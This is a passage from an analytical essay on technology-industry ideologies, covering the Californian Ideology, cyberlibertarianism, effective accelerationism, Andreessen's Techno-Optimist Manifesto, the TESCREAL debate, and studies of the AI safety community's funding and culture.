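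They could do this because they believed in technological determinism, the idea that technology settles what kind of society people will have. In the 1960s the media theorist Marshall McLuhan predicted that electronic media would take power away from big business and big government. Radicals concluded that computer networks would become an "electronic agora" where anyone could speak without censorship. Allies of the Republican politician Newt Gingrich expected an electronic marketplace where anyone could become an entrepreneur. People who thought technology would create the good society by itself did not have to choose between these visions, and they could agree that the state was an obstacle.

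Barbrook and Cameron also explained why the doctrine appealed to the programmers, engineers and designers they called the "virtual class". These workers were well paid and had a lot of control over their time, but they worked on fixed-term contracts and could not count on keeping their jobs. A belief that mixed personal freedom with market discipline made sense of both their autonomy and their insecurity. Elster would have allowed this kind of explanation, since it relies only on people's position shaping their beliefs. If it is right, contract workers should hold the doctrine more firmly than colleagues with secure jobs, but Barbrook and Cameron did not test this.

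In their view, believers had to overlook how much the industry had depended on public money. IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War, and defence budgets subsidised later generations of machines. The federal government paid for almost all of the internet's development in its first twenty years. Amateurs invented the personal computer and wrote many of the internet's key programs in their spare time. When Japanese firms threatened to take over the microchip market, Californian executives who professed to distrust government joined a government-sponsored cartel.

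Believers also overlooked the people whose work they depended on, such as the non-unionised workers in Silicon Valley's unhealthy chip factories. Barbrook and Cameron compared these believers to one of their heroes, Thomas Jefferson, who wrote about liberty while owning nearly 200 people. Jefferson fitted his house with a dumb waiter that brought food up from the kitchen, so that he saw less of the slaves who prepared it. Barbrook and Cameron also suggested that the search for artificial intelligence expressed a wish for slaves who would never rebel, though they offered no evidence that AI researchers felt this way.

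The history of public funding is good evidence that private enterprise did not build the internet alone. It is weaker evidence about what governments should do next, since a state can be good at funding early research and bad at running a mature industry. Some of Barbrook and Cameron's examples are also weak. They cited Charles Babbage's Difference Engine as an early computer that public money made possible, but the British government spent more than £17,000 on it and gave up in 1842 without a finished machine. Their main example of an alternative to the Californian model was Minitel, a network that France's state telephone company launched in 1981 and spread by giving away terminals. Millions of people used it to book tickets and discuss politics years before the web existed, but it never caught on widely outside France and closed in 2012.

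Barbrook told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron were too busy to do research in the Bay Area and relied on books, magazines and online sources. They also hoped the essay would attract students to their course. He recalled that most of London's internet pioneers at the time read the *Guardian*, and that Cameron found it strange that they opposed privatising the health service but repeated *Wired* magazine's free-market arguments about the internet. If he is right, these pioneers held a set of opinions about one industry rather than a world-view in Geuss's sense. Barbrook also called ideology an "epiphenomenon", a by-product of economic conditions, so he would not expect it to explain much of what technology companies do.

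### Which counterculture?

Fred Turner, a media historian whom Barbrook credits with a more detailed account, revised this story in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, which explains that the counterculture had more than one wing. Between 1967 and 1970, tens of thousands of young Americans, whom Turner calls the New Communalists, set out to found communes, many because they had given up on politics. While the New Left marched against the Vietnam War, the New Communalists hoped to change society by changing people's consciousness, using small-scale tools that ranged from axes to LSD.

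In 1968 Stewart Brand began publishing the Whole Earth Catalog. It listed fringed deerskin jackets alongside the latest Hewlett-Packard calculators, and later editions printed letters from technology researchers next to reports from rural hippies. Brand brought the same kinds of people together again in 1985 on an online forum called the WELL. In 1993 members of his circle helped create Wired, which later put Newt Gingrich on its cover.

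Turner's account removes much of the puzzle that Barbrook and Cameron started from. They thought the hippies had lost their battle with the establishment and that industry had absorbed what was left of their ideals. According to Turner, the New Communalists liked technology and enterprise early on, so joining industry was much less of a betrayal of their ideals. Turner's evidence is also stronger, because he follows particular people from one project to the next, as a claim about lineage requires. But it covers the late 1960s to the late 1990s, so a critic who wants to connect Brand's circle to today's AI executives has to supply the later links.

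David Golumbia, an American scholar of literature and digital culture who died in 2023, went further and called the whole tradition right-wing. In *Cyberlibertarianism*, published in 2024, he defined his target as the belief that digital technology is or should be beyond the control of democratic governments. He noticed that its adherents alternate between saying that governments cannot regulate the internet and saying that they must not. Someone who believed regulation was impossible would have little reason to campaign against it.

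In *The Uses of Disorder*, a sympathetic review, Galloway (2024) describes how Golumbia made his case person by person and organisation by organisation. For example, Golumbia documented the racism and antisemitism of Tim May, who wrote the "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto", and argued that the 2012 campaign against two US copyright bills mainly helped Silicon Valley at Hollywood's expense. Golumbia left out AI, but Galloway thinks it fits the argument because AI companies need huge amounts of other people's writing and images and want to use them without paying or asking permission.

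*David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, published in *Logos*, is a hostile review by a scholar whose own work Golumbia had criticised, but many of its complaints are specific enough to check. According to the review, Golumbia spent about forty pages on Edward Snowden, who leaked US surveillance documents, without citing anything Snowden had written, not even his memoir. Golumbia also confused two lawsuits over surveillance, and he used a 2020 appeals court decision to argue that the surveillance was harmless, although the court had ruled that the programme broke the law.

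The reviewer's most damaging objection is to Golumbia's description of cyberlibertarianism as "inchoate", by which Golumbia meant that its leading figures often conceal their politics. A critic who assumes this can treat anything they say as a disguise, so no statement of theirs could count as evidence against attributing the ideology to them.

### From thermodynamics to a duty to accelerate

The slide between "cannot" and "must not" that Golumbia noticed has a close relative in effective accelerationism. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos, announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022. Soon afterwards he and several other pseudonymous authors set out its principles in an online post. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

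1. The laws of thermodynamics favour arrangements of matter that are good at capturing energy and giving it off as heat.
2. Living things are arrangements of this kind, and intelligence makes them better at finding and using energy.
3. Markets are also a form of intelligence, because they direct resources towards whatever helps a civilisation grow.
4. The universe therefore tends towards larger and smarter civilisations, and nobody can stop this process.
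5. People should therefore speed it up, above all by developing AI, even if the minds that eventually spread through space are not human.

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a highly critical essay on the movement, treats the physics as decoration meant to impress engineers. But the post refers to real results, among them a theorem that the physicist Gavin Crooks proved in the late 1990s. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

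P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, and if σ is 20, it is about 485 million times as likely. A breaking egg produces far more entropy than that, so nobody sees one reassemble itself.

This does not show that matter tends to become intelligent. The theorem compares a process with its reverse and does not predict which of two different processes will prevail. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter under a steady supply of energy sometimes organises itself to absorb and release more of it, which comes closer to supporting the first step. But releasing energy has little to do with thinking, since the Sun gives off more energy in one second than humanity would use in half a million years at the present rate.

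Even if the first four steps were right, the fifth would not follow, because the first four describe what happens and the fifth is a claim about what people ought to do. David Hume observed that writers on morals often move from one kind of claim to the other without explaining how. Thermodynamics also ensures that every human body will eventually decay, but it does not follow that doctors should speed up the decay. If nobody can stop the growth of intelligence, it does not need a movement to support it, and if people can stop it, physics does not determine whether they should. Presenting a value judgement as a fact is one of the ideological errors Geuss lists.

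Accelerationists could repair the argument by adding the missing value judgement that intelligence is good and the universe should contain as much of it as possible. Some philosophers would accept that, but the argument would then depend mainly on the value judgement rather than the physics. The new premise also resembles the longtermist view that Torres attacks, and it may not favour speed. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for someone who wants as many happy future lives as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A delay loses only a tiny part of a future that could last for billions of years, whereas extinction loses all of it. So an accelerationist who wants to fill the universe with minds still has to show that going faster does not make extinction more likely.

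### Accelerationism as a corrective

Nadia Asparouhova, who writes about tech industry culture, thinks people joined e/acc for reasons that have little to do with physics. Her defence of the movement, *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024), begins with the public's turn against technology companies in the 2010s, which left many engineers ashamed of their work. Verdon said that large companies made engineers hate themselves, and that he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes."

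Asparouhova accepts part of the case against the old optimism. She borrows Thiel's distinction between people who expect a better future without knowing how it will come about and people who have a plan for one. Her example of the first group is a programmer who taught a homeless man in New York to code in 2013. They built an app together, but two years later the man was still homeless and had stopped coding. She thinks technologists have since become more practical, and that many now work on problems such as clean energy and housing with people who understand those problems.

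She also argues that critics have misread e/acc's politics. Its founders say they support work on making AI safe, which one of them calls "reliability engineering", and object only to letting fear direct research. Supporters who answered a Twitter poll about their politics split about evenly between left and right. This informal poll is weak evidence, but it counts against calling everyone in the movement right-wing.

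Asparouhova admits that e/acc has no programme, so she is mostly defending a change of mood. Engineers may well do better work if they are proud of it, but we can't judge from that whether what they are building is safe. Verdon's remark also helps the critics, because Rosen would tell engineers to distrust an ideology designed to cheer them up. Some supporters, however, may have accepted it for other reasons.

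Asparouhova also explains her opponents' views psychologically. She suggests that AI safety appeals to people who would rather predict human behaviour with mathematics than learn from experience, and that people in a slumping industry may want regulation because it makes them feel important. She gives no evidence for either suggestion, and by Bloor's rule both need as much support as a critic's account of Verdon's motives does.

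### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Unlike Verdon, who argued from physics, Marc Andreessen argues from economics. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which his investment firm published in October 2023, he claims that nearly everything good comes from growth, and that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He says free markets are the best way to organise a technological economy because prices bring together knowledge that no central planner could collect. He calls technology and markets together the "techno-capital machine", which he says drives an "upward spiral" of prosperity.

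Andreessen's manifesto has a section on enemies, which he describes as bad ideas rather than bad people. They include central planning, bureaucracy and monopoly. He also says that a campaign of demoralisation has gone on for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the "precautionary principle". He groups Yudkowsky's main concern with Gebru's, although Gebru regards Yudkowsky's as part of a dangerous ideology.

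Andreessen also cites some evidence that other people would share in the gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. This is a serious objection to the assumption that whatever enriches investors must impoverish everyone else. But Nordhaus studied the second half of the twentieth century, when companies still needed workers, and the split could be different for a technology that can do most people's jobs.

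Andreessen's charge that slowing AI amounts to a form of murder depends on how much risk a delay would remove. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 30 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points (30 million divided by 8 billion). Andreessen is right that delay could cause a terrible loss of life, and people who want a delay should count that loss. But they are not indifferent to death if they think the danger is large. In an essay that June, Andreessen had argued that it is a category error to think AI might decide to kill everyone, because it is a machine and not alive. That does not answer the basic argument for AI risk concern, because a machine does not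 have to be alive to pursue unintended goals.

Citation Needed treats it as suspicious that Silicon Valley's philosophies so often suit people who are getting rich, and points to the lack of manifestos about community aid. This is a fair challenge, but the optimism could also come first, since someone who already expects great things from technology is more likely to become a technology investor.

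The historical record is the best support for Andreessen's optimism. The World Bank estimates that the share of people in extreme poverty fell from about 38% in 1990 to about 9% in 2019, while the death rate of children under five fell by more than half. The economists David Dollar and Aart Kraay found in a 2002 study of 92 countries that, on average, the incomes of the poorest fifth grew about as fast as everyone else's. A critic who describes belief in growth as mere ideology has to account for these large gains.

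The historical record is stronger evidence for the benefits of growth and technology than for the benefits of leaving things to the market. The biggest fall in poverty took place in China, where the government opened the economy to private business but kept control of the banks and much of heavy industry. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10% to 25% of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Much of the rest came from advances such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides. Poor countries could use these before they became rich, and governments and international agencies often distributed them.

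### Political analyses from 2025 and 2026

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) worry more about accelerationists' faith in markets than about their faith in technology. They complain that accelerationists want to run twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system and neglect the need for new social institutions. The paper's alternative draws on post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. The fall in world poverty does not refute post-growth economics, because it mainly concerns rich countries.

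The paper contains plenty of data, but little of it bears on accelerationism. O'Neill and colleagues report, for example, that the computing power used to train leading AI models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. Their criticism of accelerationism takes up two paragraphs and relies on citations. Some of the claims they attribute to e/acc, such as that human wants are infinite, are in Andreessen's manifesto. They do not compare AI development under different economic systems. The Soviet Union had no free market and still raced to build nuclear weapons, so abolishing the profit motive might not end a race between states. Unlike many left-wing critics of the industry, they take the possibility of human extinction seriously. Their paper shows that a person can worry about AI risk and still regard the industry's optimism as a political ideology.

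In a Guardian essay of April 2025, Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor describe an "end times fascism" that unites technology billionaires with the nationalist right. They argue that both groups expect catastrophe and plan to survive it in private cities, in bunkers, on Mars or inside a fortified nation. They compare this to the Christian belief in a rapture that will lift the faithful out of a doomed world. Their evidence is mostly journalistic. It includes the statements and investments of prominent people, and policies such as Donald Trump's proposal to build "freedom cities" on federal land.

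This evidence shows that some rich people want to live beyond the reach of ordinary governments. It is less clear that they have given up on the world, because people insure their houses without expecting them to burn down. Klein and Taylor also say that this movement has no credible vision of a hopeful future, but Andreessen's manifesto consists almost entirely of a hopeful vision. They could reply that his optimism is insincere or that they have different people in mind, but each reply would need different evidence.

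Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, take the hopeful vision seriously and ask why so many technology executives admire the novels of Iain M. Banks. Banks, a Scottish socialist, imagined a civilisation called the Culture, where superintelligent machines provide for everyone and nobody has to work. Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks describes. Zuckerberg chose one of the novels for his book club, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the series the best picture of life after AGI.

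The Culture also has a secret service, Special Circumstances, which lies and kills to spread the Culture's values. Boucher and McAvan argue that executives see it as a model for their own position. If AI will eventually bring abundance for all, then lost jobs and weakened democracy look acceptable. Boucher and McAvan claim only that the novels offer a ready-made justification for people's behaviour, not that they cause it.

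Boucher and McAvan support this with close readings of the novels and with executives' statements about their reading. The quotations show that these executives like Banks, but the claim about Special Circumstances is Boucher and McAvan's own interpretation. Other readers have drawn a different lesson from the same books. Amodei cited *The Player of Games* in his 2024 essay to argue that the Culture's values are a winning strategy, and that AI could speed up progress towards democracy and the rule of law. His argument fits poorly with a general disenchantment with democracy.

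Boucher and McAvan also combine the two ideology critiques. They treat TESCREAL as the latest version of the Californian Ideology, and accelerationism, which they trace to the philosopher Nick Land, as its political programme. This would make the people who fear AI and the people who want to speed it up two branches of one movement. But e/acc's founders chose the name as a jab at effective altruism and count AI safety among their chief adversaries.

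## The objection that these labels lump people together

Torres and Gebru class both Yudkowsky and Andreessen as TESCREALists, although Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI research and Andreessen thinks slowing it causes deaths. Opponents of the label doubt that a category broad enough to include both men reveals much about either. Some belong to the movements the acronym covers, while others write from the left and share much of Torres's hostility to Silicon Valley's billionaires.

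A label can group very different people and still be useful. "Protestant" covers both Quakers and Southern Baptists. Historians of the Reformation need the word, but it is a poor guide to whether someone will fight in a war. The objection to lumping is strongest when a critic uses a label to infer something that the people it covers do not share.

### Premises, thought experiments and campaigning

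Brennan's 2024 essay against the label appeared in Asterisk, a magazine that began in 2022 to publish ideas from in and around effective altruism. Brennan's account of the movement is worth checking because of that connection, and so is Torres's, because Torres broke with longtermism.

Brennan accepts that debates about AI in Silicon Valley often rest on shared assumptions, but accuses Torres of treating the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. At a meeting about where to build a stadium, everyone talks as if the city will build one, including the councillor who voted against it. Similarly, Brennan says it is not unusual for an effective altruist to be convinced by the arguments about dangerous AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. Only surveys can show how common such people are.

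In Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, David Wood, a former smartphone executive, identifies as a transhumanist and a singularitarian, and finds ideas worth supporting in every part of the TESCREAL acronym except longtermism. He wants technology to improve the lives of people alive today, and counts anything that kills large numbers of them as a catastrophe. Wood probably meets even the stricter of Torres's two definitions of a TESCREAList, which requires endorsing most of the ideologies. But the label could lead a reader to infer, wrongly, that he would dismiss a disaster that left survivors.

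Torres has since written in an FAQ that the label does not cover effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare. This answers the complaint for people who share almost none of the beliefs. It doesn't answer it for Wood, who shares most of them but lacks the one Torres considers most dangerous.

Brennan also thinks that Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Torres criticises Yudkowsky, for example, for arguing that torturing one person would be better than letting dust specks get into the eyes of more people than there are atoms in the universe. Nobody will ever face that choice. Moral philosophers invent such cases to find out where a principle fails. Brennan cites studies by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel to show that ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions in their daily lives.

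Brennan admits that effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of their philosophical conclusions. But they try to refuse the wilder ones, which they call "getting off the crazy train". When counting future lives implies that someone should kill four people to reduce extinction risk very slightly, they generally treat the result as a paradox to solve. Nick Beckstead, whose dissertation Torres quotes against longtermism, co-wrote a paper on this problem. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the movement, has consistently advised people not to take harmful jobs.

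Brennan is right that a critic can't read people's plans off their thought experiments, but concedes that nobody has a principled rule for when to stop following such reasoning, and some people follow it further than others. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried, with a caveat about how to value the copies, was willing to keep playing. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, but the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is only about one in 840. The interview shows that one of effective altruism's most powerful members took a thought experiment of this kind more seriously than Brennan's account suggests, though it does not show that such reasoning led to his fraud, which other effective altruists condemned.

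Brennan also complains that Torres makes ordinary campaigning sound sinister. Torres objects to activities such as raising money, taking part in governments and the United Nations, advising people on how to talk to journalists, and avoiding needless controversy. As Brennan says, all social movements do these things, and Gebru and Torres do some of them too. A critic can still ask why a small movement with a few very rich donors should have so much access to governments, but that question is about money and democracy, and it would arise even if the movement's ideas were harmless.

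Towards the end of the essay, Brennan takes a striking sentence by Torres, draws its most extreme consequence and attributes that consequence to Torres, much as Torres does with longtermists. Torres once proposed "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated this, but asks what would happen to premature babies who need intensive care, and concludes that Torres opposes "even the most necessary control of nature".

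### The charge of conspiracy theory

James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher, made a harsher accusation in their 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They say the critics have imagined a toxic, reactionary bundle of ideologies that a "cabal" of Silicon Valley elites promotes, and that this style of analysis always misleads. They share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of the ideologies, and certainly of the billionaires. But in their view, each philosophy in the acronym has a progressive wing that the critics ignore, and the left needs a futurism of its own. They argued against the acronym again in 2025 on the podcast Bungacast.

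In *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective*, Hughes describes a "technoprogressive" tendency that has run through Enlightenment thought for 250 years, though only a few thinkers, including Wood, use the word today. Such a tradition does exist; the physicist J. D. Bernal, a communist, imagined in 1929 that people would replace most of their bodies with machinery and live in space. If communists and libertarians can both hold transhumanist beliefs, those beliefs do not imply a particular politics, which weakens the coherence claim. It weakens the influence claim less, because Gebru and Torres are mainly interested in who paid for the race to build AGI, and a progressive wing without billionaires may have had little effect on that race.

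When someone shared Hughes and Sennesh's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called its talk of conspiracy theories bad faith. The commenter agreed that including cosmism was a stretch, but said that the other movements obviously overlap and that their labels all fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The commenter added that political movements always put their opponents in unflattering categories, and that doing so is not alleging a conspiracy. This defence of the critics is more telling because the acronym is aimed at that forum's members.

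Knowing what makes something a conspiracy theory helps in judging the charge. The sociologist Bruno Latour worried in 2004 that critical social science and conspiracy theories had come to look alike, since both appeal to powerful agents working in secret. Venugopal (2025), in *What is the difference between critical and conspiracy theories?*, finds no firm boundary between them. The psychologist Karen Douglas and colleagues define conspiracy theories as theories that posit hidden actions, assume that many people coordinate them, and resist falsification because the conspirators supposedly hide the evidence. Venugopal objects that such definitions also include much respectable critical theory.

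Venugopal's main case is the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, whom critical scholars had long admired for his work on emergency powers. In 2020 Agamben called the Covid-19 epidemic an invention that gave governments a pretext for extending such powers, and many of the same scholars denounced him as a conspiracy theorist. Venugopal finds that Agamben's ideas and taste for exaggeration had not changed, but the populist right now agreed with him. Venugopal concludes that "conspiracy theory" is a label people use to discredit a theory rather than a distinct kind of theory. If so, Hughes and Sennesh have responded to one label that lumps people together by using another.

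That conclusion goes too far, because a blurred boundary does not make all theories equally good. Everest is a mountain even though no exact height separates hills from mountains. Arguments can depend on hidden coordination or resist counter-evidence to different degrees, and these are faults whatever people call them.

Gebru and Torres's argument depends little on hidden coordination. Their evidence is mostly public, and they accept that some people who work on AGI may not realise how close they are to these communities, whereas members of a conspiracy know that they are in one. By contrast, the conspiracy theorists described in *Fear of a transhumanist future* see brain–computer interfaces and DNA alteration as evidence of a plan for global tyranny, though many of them welcome similar technologies if they come from extraterrestrials.

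Some people who have adopted the acronym come closer to a conspiracy theory than Gebru and Torres do. Troy's *Understanding TESCREAL* links the bundle to Eurasianism, a Russian nationalist doctrine, and to Vladimir Putin's agenda. Troy seems to make the link mainly through cosmism, which began with Russian philosophers. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog quotes these passages in *Against TESCREALISM* and points out that the Effective Altruism Forum mentions Putin mainly as someone whose invasion of Ukraine made the end of the world more likely. Gebru and Torres include only Goertzel's modern cosmism in their list, so they don't make this mistake. But it shows how easily a reader can attribute the worst feature of one movement to the other six.

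The labels' resistance to counter-evidence is a more serious problem. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a defence of the label posted on LessWrong, grants that TESCREALists may reasonably dislike the name, "though it doesn't change the fact that they are" TESCREALists. It adds that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, but that many don't call themselves one because the outlook is so common there. One reader replied that people could say the same about any slur.

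People are not the final authority on their own beliefs, since many racists deny being racist. But if a critic applies a label to people who reject it or have never used the word, the critic must say what would count as evidence against the label. David Golumbia raised the same problem for the critique of industry optimism when he called cyberlibertarianism "inchoate". Torres's FAQ does better because it describes people the label does not fit. Hughes and Sennesh's charge is therefore unfair to Gebru and Torres where it concerns coordination, but partly fair to some defenders of the acronym where it concerns evidence.

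### A bundle for the critics

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that anyone can invent a category that makes a view look bad. An opponent of democracy could group democracy, fascism and communism under an invented ideology of rule by the people, "Demotism", and then blame democracy for the deaths the other two caused.

*The Great Idolatry* groups the critics of TESCREAL under a similar label, "R9PRESENTATIONALism". The acronym has 23 parts, nine of which begin with P, and they range from "relational" and "postcritical" to "activist" and "localist". Gebru and Torres based their own grouping on grounds such as shared roots and shared beliefs about humanity's ultimate fate, and the essay finds equivalents among their allies. It traces opposition to technological utopias back to Jesuits, and later to royalist Anglicans, who defended ritual, tradition and free will against Calvinists. The essay says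 this outlook then passed to conservative enemies of the French Revolution, to artists and humanists who disliked industrial society, and finally to left-wing activists after the 1960s. The charge of discriminatory attitudes also has a counterpart, since people who praise humaneness often call their opponents "soulless" or "ghouls".

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether this was a joke. One asked whether it was satire, and another found the acronym absurd but the history serious and interesting. A third said it worked better as satire, because Gebru and Torres object to a particular group's fantasies about technology and not to progress in general. The same reader added that Calvin would have been far more scathing about effective altruism than Gebru or Torres. The author replied seriously and promised to cite sources in later instalments.

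Even if its history is wrong, the counter-label shows how few links a critic needs to connect a set of ideas. Seven movements form 21 possible pairs, but a chain of six links joins them all. The 23 parts of R9PRESENTATIONALism form 253 pairs, and 22 links join them. The share of pairs that the critic has to connect therefore falls from 29% to 9% with the longer list. A critic with a long list and enough sources will nearly always succeed, whether or not the ideas form a system, so this method can't distinguish real ideologies from invented ones. To do that, the critic has to examine the pairs that the chain leaves out and ask, for example, whether effective altruists have any particular reason to be Extropians.

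TESCREAL holds up better than its rival in this comparison. *The Great Idolatry* connects Gebru to seventeenth-century Jesuits through a long series of writers, many of whom she may never have read. Gebru and Torres can name living people who belonged to several of the TESCREAL movements at once, and donors who funded more than one. The comparison weakens arguments from resemblance and distant ancestry, but it doesn't weaken this evidence of contact between the movements.

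Wood also offers an acronym, CASHAP, for five tendencies that worry Wood more than TESCREAL does, including accelerationism and hype. But Wood says these tendencies do not always belong together, so CASHAP is only a list of complaints and does not depend on any links between them.

### Labels for the optimists

Some of the labels used by critics of industry optimism invite the same objection. In *‘Headed for technofascism’*, a 2025 Guardian essay, Becca Lewis argues that the technology industry had reactionary foundations almost from the beginning. Her examples from the 1990s include a magazine cover story that lamented the "pussification" of tech and a chief executive who attacked a Black civil rights leader's call for more diverse hiring. These examples are good evidence about some influential people but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, which had given 70 to 80 percent of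 its political donations to Democrats since the turn of the millennium, according to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025).

Both findings could be true if some founders and investors were well to the right of the people who worked for them. Applying "technofascism" to the whole industry obscures that possibility. "Tech right", a term that RealClearBooks credits to a 2023 post by the writer Richard Hanania, is more precise because it refers only to a faction that includes Musk and Andreessen.

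The programmer and writer Stephen Diehl makes a related objection from the critics' side. In *The Technofascist Mind*, he says he believes that the new tech elite is destroying American society. But he also thinks that "illiberal", "anti-democratic" and even "fascist" miss what is distinctive about this elite's worldview, and that people who misunderstand their opponents will struggle to resist them.

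Historians have raised a version of this objection to the label "Californian Ideology." Fred Turner separated the commune-builders from the New Left, in effect accusing Barbrook and Cameron of lumping the two together. Their label is safer than "technofascism" in one respect, because it names a doctrine, which can exist even if nobody knows how many people hold it. The label becomes risky when a critic uses it to describe a particular executive's beliefs.

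The optimists also lump people together. Andreessen, for example, listed Yudkowsky's concerns alongside Gebru's. His grouping is partly justified, since Yudkowsky and Gebru both oppose the race to build AGI. So is Gebru and Torres's grouping of Yudkowsky with Andreessen, since both men believe that AI could transform the world. But anyone who relied on Andreessen's grouping would misunderstand Yudkowsky's reasons, and anyone who relied on Gebru and Torres's would misunderstand which policies he supports.

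## Do people worried about AI hold the beliefs attributed to them?

Torres's looser definition of a TESCREAList covers anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies, so a critic can apply the label without finding out what a person believes. Testing the claim requires knowing what people believe, and the result depends on which people the critic means. They could be the small group who founded and funded work on AI risk, the thousands who work in AI safety or belong to the communities around it, or the millions who share the concern. A description that fits Yudkowsky may not fit an engineer who joined a safety team last year, and may fit almost no one who tells a pollster that AI could threaten humanity.

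The evidence also differs between groups. Founders and funders have left essays, emails and grant records. Surveys cover members of the field, and other studies examine how the field recruits and publishes. Polls and surveys of AI researchers show how common the concern is outside the field, but they can't show what motivated the founders.

### Founders and funders

The attribution is best supported for the founders, because they wrote so much about their beliefs. Yudkowsky joined the Extropian mailing list in his teens. In a 2007 essay he defended transhumanism as ordinary humanism without an age limit, arguing that if it is good to save the life of a six-year-old, it is also good to save a 150-year-old. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Critics don't need to infer these two men's beliefs from donors or conference programmes.

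The evidence on funders is more mixed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute's arguments and declined to recommend giving it money. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the danger and was leading Open Philanthropy, which became the field's best-known donor. He changed his mind after years of discussion with effective altruists and Rationalists, as Gebru and Torres would expect. But in 2012 he was already a leading figure in what became effective altruism and found the case for AI risk weak, so accepting one part of the bundle did not commit him to the rest.

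Donors' beliefs are also poor evidence of what the people they fund believe. Effective altruists dominate the funding of AI safety, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. These grants show which research the donors value, but someone can take a grant to study deception in chatbots without holding any view about settling space. The field is also becoming less dependent on donors. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data analysis posted on LessWrong, estimates that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, after Britain, Canada and other countries had begun to fund the field.

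### How ideas spread within the field

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published the most detailed academic study of the field's culture in First Monday in 2024. Their subject is what they call the AI safety "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examined four places where it forms and passes on its ideas:

- Online community-building, through web forums and career advice, brings people in. A typical recruit might be a computer science student who joins a reading group, starts following the forums and then takes a job at an AI company on the strength of what they have read there.
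- Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive help members decide what is urgent.
- Research papers turn moral concerns into technical problems. Many of them circulate on the forums.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the community considers important.

The best-known prize shows why such mechanisms are hard to interpret. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Sam Bankman-Fried's money, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly raise or lower its estimates of the danger from AI. The offer drew more people into a debate on the fund's terms, but it also invited them to show the fund was wrong.

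Ahmed and colleagues contend that overlapping communities have merged into one, and that effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk are foundational to AI safety. Princeton CITP, the university centre where they did the research, described the project as a study of a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". Like Gebru and Torres, they claim that these movements form a coherent whole, but their claim is more modest because it doesn't depend on cosmism or Extropianism. It is also easier to defend, because longtermism gives people a direct reason to study existential risk.

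The study also doesn't establish what share of members hold each belief. Ideas can be foundational to a field without every member accepting them. Economists don't have to be utilitarians to use indifference curves, which they still do, though Francis Edgeworth, who introduced the curves in 1881, was a committed utilitarian. The four mechanisms would spread a well-supported idea as readily as a dogma.

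Transformer gives some reasons to worry about dogma. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area work with, live with and date one another. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Such people will rarely meet a reviewer who doubts their starting assumptions. But newcomers are also arriving quickly. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, so a description of the field's culture in 2022 may fit only a minority of its current members.

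### What co-authorship can reveal

Members of a closed community should rarely write papers with outsiders. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller looked for this pattern between AI safety and AI ethics, Gebru's field, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. They classed papers with keywords from only one list as "pure" safety or "pure" ethics, and the rest as mixed. They then linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

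They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, the figure would have been about half. A chain of five or fewer collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

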